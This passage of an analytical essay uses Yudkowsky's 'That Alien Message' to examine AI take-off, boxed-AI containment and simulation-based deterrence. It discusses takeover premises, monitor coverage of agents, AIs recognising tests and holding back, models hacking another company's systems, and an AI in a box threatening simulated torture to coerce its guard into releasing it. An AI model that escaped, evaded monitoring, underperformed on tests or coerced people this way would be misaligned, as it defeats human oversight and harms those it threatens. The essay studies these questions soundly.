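The forum solved it in two days. One participant recognised that the file used the standard format in which computers store decimal numbers. Others noticed that many numbers were followed by their own negatives, and the eventual solver saw that some were exactly half of an earlier number. The solver posted a program that reproduced the file bit for bit.

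The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but conceded that the test had been too easy, because every programmer knows the format and the file contained the program's entire run. The people in the story see only a projection of a small part of a universe, in a format that nobody on Earth designed.

Within weeks, *Challenge* gave the same forum a harder puzzle. The program to be found was about as long as the first one and used only basic operations, such as whole-number arithmetic, but took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The person who set the puzzle expected nobody to succeed, and thought failure would help show how bad humans are at working backwards from data to fairly simple programs.

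A short program can be very hard to find, but Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computing time, so this difficulty doesn't affect it. An encrypted file is an extreme case. The program that wrote it may be short, and once the file is somewhat longer than the program and its secret key together, the ideal reasoner will probably have identified both. If the cipher is good, no computer anyone could build would find them. How much a boxed AI could learn therefore depends partly on whether its world contains clues that can be followed one at a time, as the halves and negatives could be in the contest.

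### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the story's physics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, to predict where each planet would go next. On systems it had never seen, it scored above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

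Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them, but Newton found the force that produces the ellipses. To see whether the network was more like Kepler or Newton, the researchers trained it a little more on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. If it had already learned the law of gravity, a few examples should have been enough. When the researchers gave it 1 per cent of the correct forces for our solar system, its predictions for the rest were badly wrong.

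They then trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a formula-searching program to find the law implied by the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of the network's answers gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's answers all five times.

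A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, because heavy and light planets follow nearly the same path. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including in the training data two correct forces from every test system, which should have let the network work out the scale. But the network may not have needed the law, because they left out the pull of the planets on one another. Every orbit is therefore an ellipse that never changes, and a network can predict it by continuing the curve. As in the falling-apple example, a learner that finds the deeper theory gains no great advantage on these data.

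In the same paper, the researchers took a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

They also gave a small version of the force test to three chatbots, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably covered Newton's law many times. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the correct force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test used only five solar systems and models from 2025, so we can learn little from it about what newer models can do.

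The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* treats the orbit result as a sign that prediction is becoming possible without understanding. A one-line law for the planets can also be applied to tides, but a patchwork of rules that works for orbits doesn't help send a rocket to the Moon.

But the failure may have had more to do with how the data was encoded. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each. At the start of training, the network had no information showing that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after training, its internal map of space was too blurred to measure distances (a circular orbit looked like a cloud of points), so it couldn't find a law that depends on them.

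Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. Given the last 100 positions, the new network used Kepler's approach. The researchers could read the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, but the forces only roughly. When they gave it only the last two positions, they could read the forces almost perfectly, but the ellipses only roughly.

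The formula for acceleration explains the change. Rearranged, it gives the next position as x₃ = 2x₂ − x₁ + aΔt². A network given only x₁ and x₂ can't reliably fit an ellipse, so it has to calculate the acceleration, a, from the planet's position. This worked because every planet in Liu's data orbited a sun with the same gravitational pull. Vafa's stars varied in mass, and a network can't calculate a star's pull from two positions alone.

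The network can represent Newton's force, but it did so after people who already knew Newton's mechanics had chosen how much of the past it received as input. Liu and colleagues also had to know what to look for inside the network, which never produced an equation. Their Newtonian network predicted distant positions less accurately than their Keplerian one, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the Keplerian network, which didn't represent the force.

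In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Panchekha ran a test closer to the story, in which the solver didn't know what it was looking at. He simulated 30 years of observations of the sun, a planet like Mars and a pole star, seen from a planet like Earth, and told ChatGPT Pro that they were measurements from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, the model had found the repeating cycles and considered a combination of two circular motions, which is roughly Copernicus's picture of the solar system, but it never reached Kepler's ellipses. This was one attempt by one model, and Panchekha thinks he may have made the task too hard by not revealing that the numbers were angles on a sphere. The false label may also have misled the model, though the makers of a boxed AI could do the same.

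These experiments support Yudkowsky's complaint that existing minds waste data, since Vafa's network trained on 20 billion symbols and still missed a law that Newton found with far fewer observations. The experiments also show that good prediction is poor evidence of what a system has worked out. A boxed AI might predict everything its makers show it without learning what produces the data, or it might, like Liu's network, contain a quantity that nobody asked it to calculate.

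### Reasoners inside the predictor

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even an ideal predictor could be manipulated by minds inside its own hypotheses. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that Solomonoff induction runs every program, and that many of these programs simulate whole universes, because the rules of a universe can be very short. Reasoning beings may evolve in some of these universes. They could work out that somebody elsewhere might be using Solomonoff induction to make an important decision, and that one of the hypotheses reads its predictions from some part of their universe. If they control that part, they can make it output correct predictions until the user trusts them, then a false one when it would serve their purposes. Like the humans in the story, they would be influencing a world that they know only by inference. Critics doubt that such programs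 would have enough weight to matter, because each must also specify where in its universe to read the predictions, and every extra bit halves its weight. Christiano replies that a program that always predicts correctly has to specify the location of the user's camera in our universe, which may take even more bits. Nobody has measured how many bits either would take. Since no computer can run Solomonoff induction, the argument applies to real systems only so far as they resemble it.

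## What the story shows about AI take-off

In Yudkowsky's story, the aliens lose control of their world three days after they start talking to the people in the box. Written out as an argument, the story has five premises:

1. The confined minds think much faster than their makers.
2. They learn more from the same data than their makers would.
3. Their makers underestimate them.
4. They have a channel through which they can affect the world outside.
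5. Their aims conflict with their makers' aims.

The conclusion is that they will take control of the outside world before their makers can respond.

Yudkowsky argues at length only for the claim about learning. He gives a little support to the claim about underestimation. Slow creatures might well begin with lessons on the word "rock", and people who fear a shutdown have a reason to play dumb. He stipulates both the difference in speed and that the aliens explain how to signal back, though he suggests how a narrow channel could widen when the humans talk the aliens into granting Internet access. On the conflict of aims, he remarks only that combining so much power with so much stupidity is dangerous.

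Besides these five premises, the conclusion requires the aliens' world to contain equipment that can be controlled remotely. In *That Alien Message*, the humans send instructions to laboratories that make the aliens' version of proteins, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. The humans must also stick to one plan for half a billion years. Finally, the aliens must have no other fast minds on their side, since a second simulated civilisation guarding their network would have had just as long to notice the plot.

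### Ten years in five milliseconds

Half a billion years is about 1.8 × 10¹¹ days. If three days pass outside in that time, the humans live about 6 × 10¹⁰ times faster than the aliens. The ten years between frames, about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, therefore last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens, who are sending ordinary video at nearly 200 frames a second. The humans spend a century or so studying how alien proteins fold, which is a twentieth of a second to the aliens.

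In Arthur Frost's 2024 script for an animated version, which Yudkowsky reviewed, the humans prepare for a million years while barely three hours pass outside. That ratio, about 3 × 10⁹, is a twentieth of the original and puts the frames a tenth of a second apart. The plot works equally well with either ratio, because neither is an estimate of how fast a machine could think.

For comparison, *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, traced the fault in about two hours. This would normally have taken two to three days, so Claude was about ten times faster, counting eight-hour days.

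### Waiting for results

Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which nine go on thinking and one on waiting for experiments. If the researchers think 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to about three days, but the experiments still take a year. The whole project goes only 9.9 times faster. In general, if a fraction w of the work has to wait and the rest goes s times faster, then:

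overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/w, which is 10 here. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. The company also lists things that more intelligence can't speed up, such as finding out what a drug does over decades of use.

The story's humans face the same limit. In Frost's version, they prepare for three hours, then wait three days for laboratories to make the proteins. Thinking another thousand times faster would have saved them less than three hours out of 75.

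Yudkowsky eases the limit by letting the humans read the aliens' physics papers, from which they learn far more than the experimenters did. Researchers who can use existing results don't have to wait for new ones. For the ten-year project, cutting the waiting time helps more than any further increase in speed:

| Waiting that remains | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up at the story's ratio |
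|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.9 | 10 |
| A tenth of a year | 92 | 100 |
| A hundredth of a year | 526 | 1,000 |

But published results answer only questions close to ones somebody has already tested. Before Cavendish measured how strongly two metal balls attract each other, nobody could have looked it up in a library.

A better reasoner should also need fewer new experiments, though this too has a limit. A commenter under the story compared someone who rules out half the remaining hypotheses each day with someone who rules out a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first needs 30 days and the second needs 72. (The comment mistakenly gives lower figures.) If each day brings one yes-or-no experiment, even an ideal reasoner can't expect to finish in fewer than 30 days. Scientists who learn very little from each experiment have more to gain from better reasoning, and so do those who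 can design experiments with many possible outcomes.

Anthropic tested whether its models could save researchers from wasted work. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and showed each model only what came before. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's proposed next step with the human's. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the best model from the previous November. But in 127 other cases, where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

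Waiting also changes the speed explosion that Chalmers described, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, and a tenth of that is factory time that never shrinks. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on, but never less than 0.2 years. Ten of them take 5.6 years instead of just under four, and the total keeps growing without limit as more are added. A bottleneck can therefore rule out an infinite explosion and still leave growth that people would struggle to keep up with, since speed in this example eventually doubles about every ten weeks.

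### How present AI differs from the people in the box

The story's humans need several generations of geniuses to work out alien psychology. An AI trained on human writing can skip that work, so it needs less of the learning ability that Yudkowsky spends most of the story defending. Even if no AI could work out general relativity from a falling apple, an AI with a library might still be able to manipulate people. Access to a library also addresses an early commenter's objection that an Einstein uploaded to a fast computer and shown one frame every ten years would go mad.

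The channel is also much wider than in the story, because developers let AI agents run code and work for hours on their own. Some agents have gone further than their makers intended. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Many copies of a present-day AI can run at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Those agents can try many ideas in parallel, but they can't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. The people in the story have both numbers and speed, so running many copies gives present AI only part of their advantage.

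The parable is also weaker because the aliens didn't shape what the humans wanted, whereas developers try to train an AI to have aims they approve of. They don't fully succeed, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. But the story assumes a conflict of aims, which developers can work to prevent.

The aliens also never measure what they have made. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks each agent's actions before they take effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks. Humans see about 50 of those transcripts. Automated monitors reduce the agents' advantage in speed because they also work much faster than people. But humans see so few of the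 flagged transcripts that they depend heavily on the monitors. Measurement also helps less if an AI can recognise a test and hold back.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The story contains no intelligence explosion. Because the hardware melts whenever anyone builds a powerful AI, the humans are about as clever at the end as at the beginning, and they win through speed, numbers and patience. If the story is right, an AI could take control without improving itself. But the story is therefore no evidence about whether AI will design better AI at an increasing pace.

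Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. These figures show how much of the work Claude does, but the models could still be improving at the same rate as before.

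Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the rate of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to progress, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic wrote in its early November filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies that it had not yet found a sustained doubling.

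An outside estimate came the same week from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

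According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

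Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the redacted report, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The central estimate fits that view, though the lower estimates fall short of a doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. This somewhat supports the story's premise that makers underestimate what they have made, although here the error was in a forecast and no AI had deceived anyone.

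Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If a twelvefold gain on part of the work produced a 1.9-fold gain overall, Amdahl's law would imply that almost half the work had not sped up at all. This is only an illustration, because the twelvefold figure comes partly from informal polls, people tend to overestimate such gains, and the 1.9-fold figure covers a whole year in which most of the work used weaker models.

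The pace of progress could double once and then stay at the new rate. A take-off sustains itself only if each improvement leads to further improvements at least as large. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated how close AI research is to that point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They looked for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

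Their calculation follows one improvement around the loop. Suppose a new model scores one point higher on the Epoch index and makes research 9 per cent more productive. On their estimates, algorithms eventually become about 9 per cent more efficient, so they need about that much less computing power for the same result. Each 1 per cent of efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so the original one-point gain leads to a further gain of just under 0.6 points. That leads to another gain of about a third of a point, and the gains keep shrinking. The loop would sustain itself if each point made research about 15 per cent more productive.

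The 9 per cent figure is the fourfold gain from AI that Anthropic staff reported, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point is rising. At 15 per cent per point, the gain over 16 points would be roughly tenfold. The twelvefold gain that METR recorded looks large enough, but it is also self-reported, and it came from a more capable model, so it is spread over more points. It suggests that the September estimate may already be out of date, but it does not show that the loop has passed the threshold.

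Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If the computing power needed for that process falls to zero, the total halves and can't fall further. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI may get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, including parts of AI research, without getting much better at everything else. The people in the story, by contrast, need to be good at everything from physics to persuading aliens.

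The pace of progress is also an unreliable sign of take-off. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) implies that a self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that rapid progress can happen without such a loop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, so the forecast depends on that assumption.

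### What a parable can do

Most readers of the story side with the humans and think of the aliens as slow and rather dim, then discover that the aliens represent us. One early reader, who already knew Yudkowsky's work, wrote that the ending caught him completely off guard. The reversal shows that the time between our messages may be much longer for a confined AI than for us, which is easy to overlook. A fast enough mind may have centuries to think while the person who typed a question is at lunch.

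We can't learn from the story how likely any of this is. Yudkowsky chose a ratio of 6 × 10¹⁰, and if he had chosen 10, the aliens might have noticed the plot and switched off the machine. The laboratories, the vials and the unsuspecting alien make the ending easier to believe, but each detail makes that exact ending less probable. Multiplying probabilities for the five premises wouldn't give the risk from AI either, because an AI might take control without being much faster than people or learning more from the same data. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how fast AI systems can work, how much of that work has to wait for the outside world, and what aims their training gives them.

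## How a confined AI could judge whether its world is real

In Yudkowsky's story, people learn from flickering stars that somebody is outside their world. An AI that received no such signal would have to judge from its surroundings whether they were real, much as we do, but it would start with better information. People who wonder whether they are simulated don't know whether a mind can run on a computer or whether anybody makes simulated worlds. An AI that has read about its own field knows that it runs on a computer and that developers put copies of AI systems into artificial situations to see how they behave. It therefore can't rely much on the usual alternatives to being simulated in Bostrom's argument, that civilizations die out before they can run simulations or choose not to run them.

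Suppose developers run 99 copies of an AI in artificial situations for every copy that does real work. If a copy has no evidence about which kind it is, by the indifference principle it should be 99 per cent confident that its situation is artificial. Some people have hoped to build a world so convincing that an AI would never doubt it, while others have hoped that an AI would doubt even the real world and behave well in case somebody was watching.

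### Worlds built to be believed

In an early talk, Chalmers considered four ways of making machines steadily more intelligent, according to a blogger's account, *The leakproof singularity* (2009). He thought simulated evolution was the most likely to succeed, because evolution had already produced human intelligence and could run faster in a virtual world that people built and watched. He also thought it was the safest route, provided that nothing leaked out. One of his rules was "no red pills", a reference to the pill that characters in *The Matrix* take to leave their simulation.

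In his 2010 paper, he accepted that a world can't be fully sealed if its makers observe it, and that an AI could talk them into opening it, for instance by promising to cure diseases or end poverty. He still recommended virtual worlds for early systems because they give the makers time. If the AIs turned out badly, the makers could slow the simulation down while they worked on something else. Switching it off might be unacceptable, since he thought that would be a form of genocide if the AIs were conscious.

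An AI in such a world could reason well and still be wrong about it. If its mind ran separately from the world's physics, it would find no brain in its virtual body, and Chalmers expects it would conclude that minds are separate from matter. It would be right that its thinking happened outside its body, but it would have no way to discover the computer that ran its mind.

The philosopher Prinz (2013) objected that Chalmers's argument proves too much. If we are bound to reach superintelligence, and will make conscious digital copies of ourselves on the way, we may already be such copies. Chalmers had raised the possibility himself. He suggested that simulators might decide what to do with simulated beings when those beings start to design minds as intelligent as their own. If we are simulated, our simulators may face that decision fairly soon, though he thought it more likely that we would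 be in one of billions of simulations running unattended.

In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, Jacob Cannell proposed a much more thorough deception, in which a community of AIs would be raised to believe that they were human and would be rational to believe it. They would not try to escape, because they would have no reason to suspect that they were confined. The operators could pause or rewind the AIs' world and listen to their thoughts. They could make the world look as if nobody had designed it, or play a god who worked miracles and promised heaven to anyone who did the operators' work. They could also change the apparent facts of science so that brains seemed more powerful and computers weaker, which would lead the inhabitants to expect that building AI would take them a long time. Cannell admitted that AIs with false beliefs about computers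 would be less help in improving real ones.

He pointed out that the plot of Yudkowsky's story depends on the senders revealing themselves. If information enters a world only while somebody is building it, the inhabitants never receive a message to study. He compared them to us. He thought we are probably simulated, but that our universe doesn't contain enough information for us to learn much about what lies outside it.

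One commenter suggested asking whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant adult in the same way. He didn't rule out being simulated himself, but was confident that he was not in a simulation written by agents dumber than he was. He argued that a world has to develop from simple beginnings to look undesigned, that simulating this takes too much computation, and that inhabitants could find the traces of any shortcut. Cannell answered that the simulation need only start a few generations back, and that its approximations would look normal to the AIs because their senses would have developed inside it.

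Bostrom's simulators can take the same shortcuts because they are far cleverer than the people they deceive. Cannell's operators would have to read the inhabitants' minds and step in before any suspicions grew. But reading an artificial mind may be hard. Liu's team found Newton's force inside their network only because they already knew what to look for.

Cannell returned to the idea in a 2022 post, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. By then, developers were training their most capable systems on enormous amounts of human writing, the opposite of what he and Chalmers had advised. An AI that has read about plans to raise AIs in false worlds knows that it could be in one.

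### Doubt as a restraint

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on a message board that an AI unsure whether it was simulated might behave well to please its simulators. Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence*, where he called it "anthropic capture". The AI's reasoning about where it probably is would restrain it, even if the simulators didn't exist.

David Matolcsi worked out a detailed version in a 2024 post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. An unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people who made it. Suppose humanity avoids building one, builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values, and settles a large part of the universe. Matolcsi wants humanity's descendants to spend a little of their wealth on simulating societies that are about to build AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool an AI that has only just become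 able to take over its world.

If the simulated AI takes over and leaves the people alone, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it starts to harm people, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on. Suppose we fail to align our own AI, and it takes over the real Earth. It can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it spares us in the hope of getting the planets.

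Before the AI becomes much cleverer, it must change its own program so that it will never harm humans, and it must not first try to find out whether it is simulated. Matolcsi expects that the AI would become more confident that its world was real as it spread through space, since probably nobody would simulate so much of a universe, but by then it would already be committed. Matolcsi's simulators would punish an AI that looked for evidence because the plan works only on an AI that is still unsure. Greene's simulators also punish inhabitants who look for evidence, but only because the discovery would ruin their research.

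In the comments under his post, he gives an example that works like Bostrom's formula. Suppose that half of all civilisations succeed in aligning their AI, and that each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated AIs for every real one that takes over, so a young AI should have a credence of two thirds that it is simulated. The credence can be high even if success is much rarer, as long as each successful civilisation runs enough simulations. If one civilisation in a thousand succeeds and runs a million of them, there are a million simulated AIs for every 999 real ones, and the credence is 99.9 per cent.

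The plan gives an AI some unusual evidence about whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi thinks his simulators should create only beings who will eventually be glad to exist. An AI that was constantly miserable, with no prospect of improvement, could therefore infer that no such simulators had made it and that it was free to kill everyone. He would accept that risk rather than drop the principle. He also suggests that the simulators could tamper with an AI's thoughts when it tried to estimate how likely its makers were to succeed. A real AI that arrived at a very low estimate then couldn't trust it. This suggestion puts Birch's worry about simulated physicists to practical use.

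He doesn't think the plan would make an unaligned AI safe. An AI in a hurry to beat its rivals might kill many people while taking over, and lose only part of its reward. Some AIs might want things that no decent simulator would give them, and some might not take the argument seriously.

### Three signs of reality

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of hope in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a plan they have heard from AI researchers, in which developers train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times. When the developers finally release it into the real world, the AI is supposed to suspect that it is in another simulation.

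Yudkowsky and Soares list three signs that could tell a confined AI its world is real. First, the real world is big and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from. It contains evolved primates who could have built the AI and far more computing power than the AI needs to run. The game *Minecraft*, by contrast, has no laws that could produce an AI. Second, the real world reacts intelligently. If the AI used all its superhuman ability to make a trade on the stock market, people might respond with a billion trades of their own over the next day. The developers could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but not a billion human reactions to a move cleverer than any human could make. Third, the real world is the first place the AI has been in whose laws are simple and also account for the AI itself, whereas a simulated environment looks like a video game with an AI added to it.

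These are good reasons to think that present-day developers couldn't fool a superintelligence for long, and Matolcsi accepts that they couldn't. But these reasons don't help the AI rule out the simulators he describes. A faithful simulation of the Earth would contain primates, data centres and simple physical laws, so the AI would expect to see these whether or not it was simulated. The traders would also react as intelligently as real ones, because the simulators would be running the traders' minds.

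Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that a superintelligence might worry a little about very advanced simulators. But they argue that it has no particular reason to think such simulators care what it does to humans, and that some alien might equally be upset if it *didn't* kill them. This shifts the dispute from whether the AI can recognise reality to what its simulators would want.

### Guessing which AIs exist

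Soares pressed another objection in the comments under Matolcsi's post, based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality keeps splitting into branches where different things happen. He argued that our chance of success is not the same as the share of branches in which we succeed. You might give humanity a 20 per cent chance because you don't know enough, even though nearly all the branches that start from today end the same way. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, then about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeds. Even if the survivors in that branch gave up everything they had, they could hardly secure one star for the people in all the others. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad. He adds that the successful civilisation could have branched off from ours 200 years ago rather than today, or simply be similar enough to ours to have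 thought of the same plan.

Soares also thinks that the simulators could not guess which AIs to simulate. He compares their task to describing a chamber of gas that was once squeezed into a corner. You could easily invent an arrangement of particles that looks right, but almost no such arrangement would return to the corner if you ran time backwards. You would have to simulate the gas from the beginning to find the ones that do. In the same way, the simulators could invent any number of plausible planets with plausible AIs, but physics would have produced very few of them.

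Suppose it takes N more bits to pick out an AI's situation from everything simulators might invent than from everything physics actually produces. Simulators are then 2ᴺ times less likely than physics to produce that situation. By Soares's reasoning, the AI should divide its odds of being simulated by 2ᴺ, unless there are exponentially many simulations to compensate. If N is only 20, a credence of two thirds falls to about one in half a million.

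Matolcsi replied that the AI is no better at this than the simulators. It sees that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes and that one of them has a certain name. But it can't work out how often physics produces a world with those features, so it finds each one equally surprising whether the world is real or invented. Seeing them therefore leaves its credence at two thirds.

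I would expect an ideal reasoner to side with Soares and a young AI to be in the position that Matolcsi describes.

To use the mismatch as evidence, an AI has to calculate which worlds physics produces, and Soares himself argues that this calculation is too hard even for simulators with whole galaxies of computers. He replies that the AI can assume its observations have a simple explanation, which favours a real history over an invented one. But he calls this an inelegant hack and admits that nobody has a proper theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason. Soares and his opponent did not persuade each other, and each offered to bet $100 on the verdict of outside judges.

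In another discussion on LessWrong, a commenter argued that anyone clever enough to fool a superintelligence could read its program and see what it would do, and so wouldn't need to test it. Others replied that judging a program might be harder than building a convincing world. The objection also doesn't apply to Matolcsi's plan, because his simulators want to influence real AIs, not learn about the simulated ones.

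### What restraint costs and earns

Whether doubt would restrain an AI depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose that leaving humanity alone would cost it a millionth of the resources it could otherwise have, if its world is real. If its world is simulated, the simulators will reward restraint with real resources worth a thousandth of that total. Let p be its credence in being simulated, c the cost and r the reward. An AI that wants as many real resources as possible should then leave us alone if:

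p × r > (1 − p) × c

With these figures, restraint is the better choice once p is above about 0.1 per cent. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one is less generous, and an AI should accept it only if p is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. He says that ten is a made-up number, which the simulators could raise.

By sparing us, an AI may give up more than a planet. An AI that didn't care about people could turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and sparing us might slow it down. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Allowing for rival aliens, Matolcsi estimates the loss at no more than a hundred-millionth. If the simulators gave the AI a ten-millionth in return, it would again get ten times what it gave up.

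All these figures assume that every simulator rewards restraint. Suppose instead that a share q of the possible simulators reward it, while a share h give the same prize for the opposite. The two partly cancel, and the condition becomes:

p × (q − h) × r > (1 − p) × c

| Simulators who reward restraint | Simulators who reward the opposite | Restraint pays if credence in being simulated is above |
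|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 51% | 49% | 4.8% |
| 50.1% | 49.9% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | (never) |
| 0.1% | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, nearly all the simulators are indifferent to what the AI does. When the numbers who reward harm and who reward restraint are almost equal, a tiny change in the AI's view of the simulators' motives matters more than a large change in how likely it thinks they are to exist. If slightly more of them reward harm than restraint, doubting that its world is real gives the AI a reason to harm us.

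Matolcsi has a fair reply to the suggestion that the motives cancel out. The descendants of a species like ours would have an obvious reason to spend resources on protecting people, but it is hard to think of anyone who would spend resources on having them killed. He also hopes that AIs will read his post, because it is evidence that some humans want to carry out the plan. These points make an even split unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against the last row, in which hardly any simulators care.

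The calculation also assumes that the AI wants resources outside its own world. An AI that wants only to survive would care much more about not being switched off than about gaining an extra planet, so Matolcsi thinks the simulators could ask more of it. They would guarantee survival to an AI that handed power to a successor with human values, give a 50 per cent chance of survival to one that only spared people, and give at most a 25 per cent chance to one that harmed them needlessly.

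### When the AI makes the threat

An AI could also use this reasoning on a human. In a puzzle that Stuart Armstrong posed in 2010, an AI in a box tells its guard, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. When this doesn't persuade Dave, the AI adds that it will put every copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and will torture only those who refuse to release it. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

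If there are three million copies, the indifference principle gives Dave about a one in three million chance of being the original. Adam Elga, the philosopher whose brain-in-a-vat example Birch borrowed, had considered a similar case, in which Dr Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and should surrender.

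Dave has more reason for doubt, because he has only the AI's word that the copies exist. To make them, it would need enormous computing power and detailed knowledge of his brain, which it could hardly get from a conversation over a text terminal. If he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it can do what it claims, and reasons as Bostrom does, his credence in being a copy is about 1 per cent.

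Even if Dave is convinced that he is probably a copy, he may still be right to refuse. A copy can't let anything out, so the AI escapes only if the original gives in. The copies think as the original does, like Greene's Margarets, and will probably make the same choice. Dave is in effect choosing for all of them, and has to weigh the copies' suffering against what the AI would do to everyone else if it got out. If he would always refuse, an AI that knows him well enough to copy him also knows that the threat won't work. But commenters on the puzzle pointed out that an AI could commit itself to making the threat whatever Dave's policy was.

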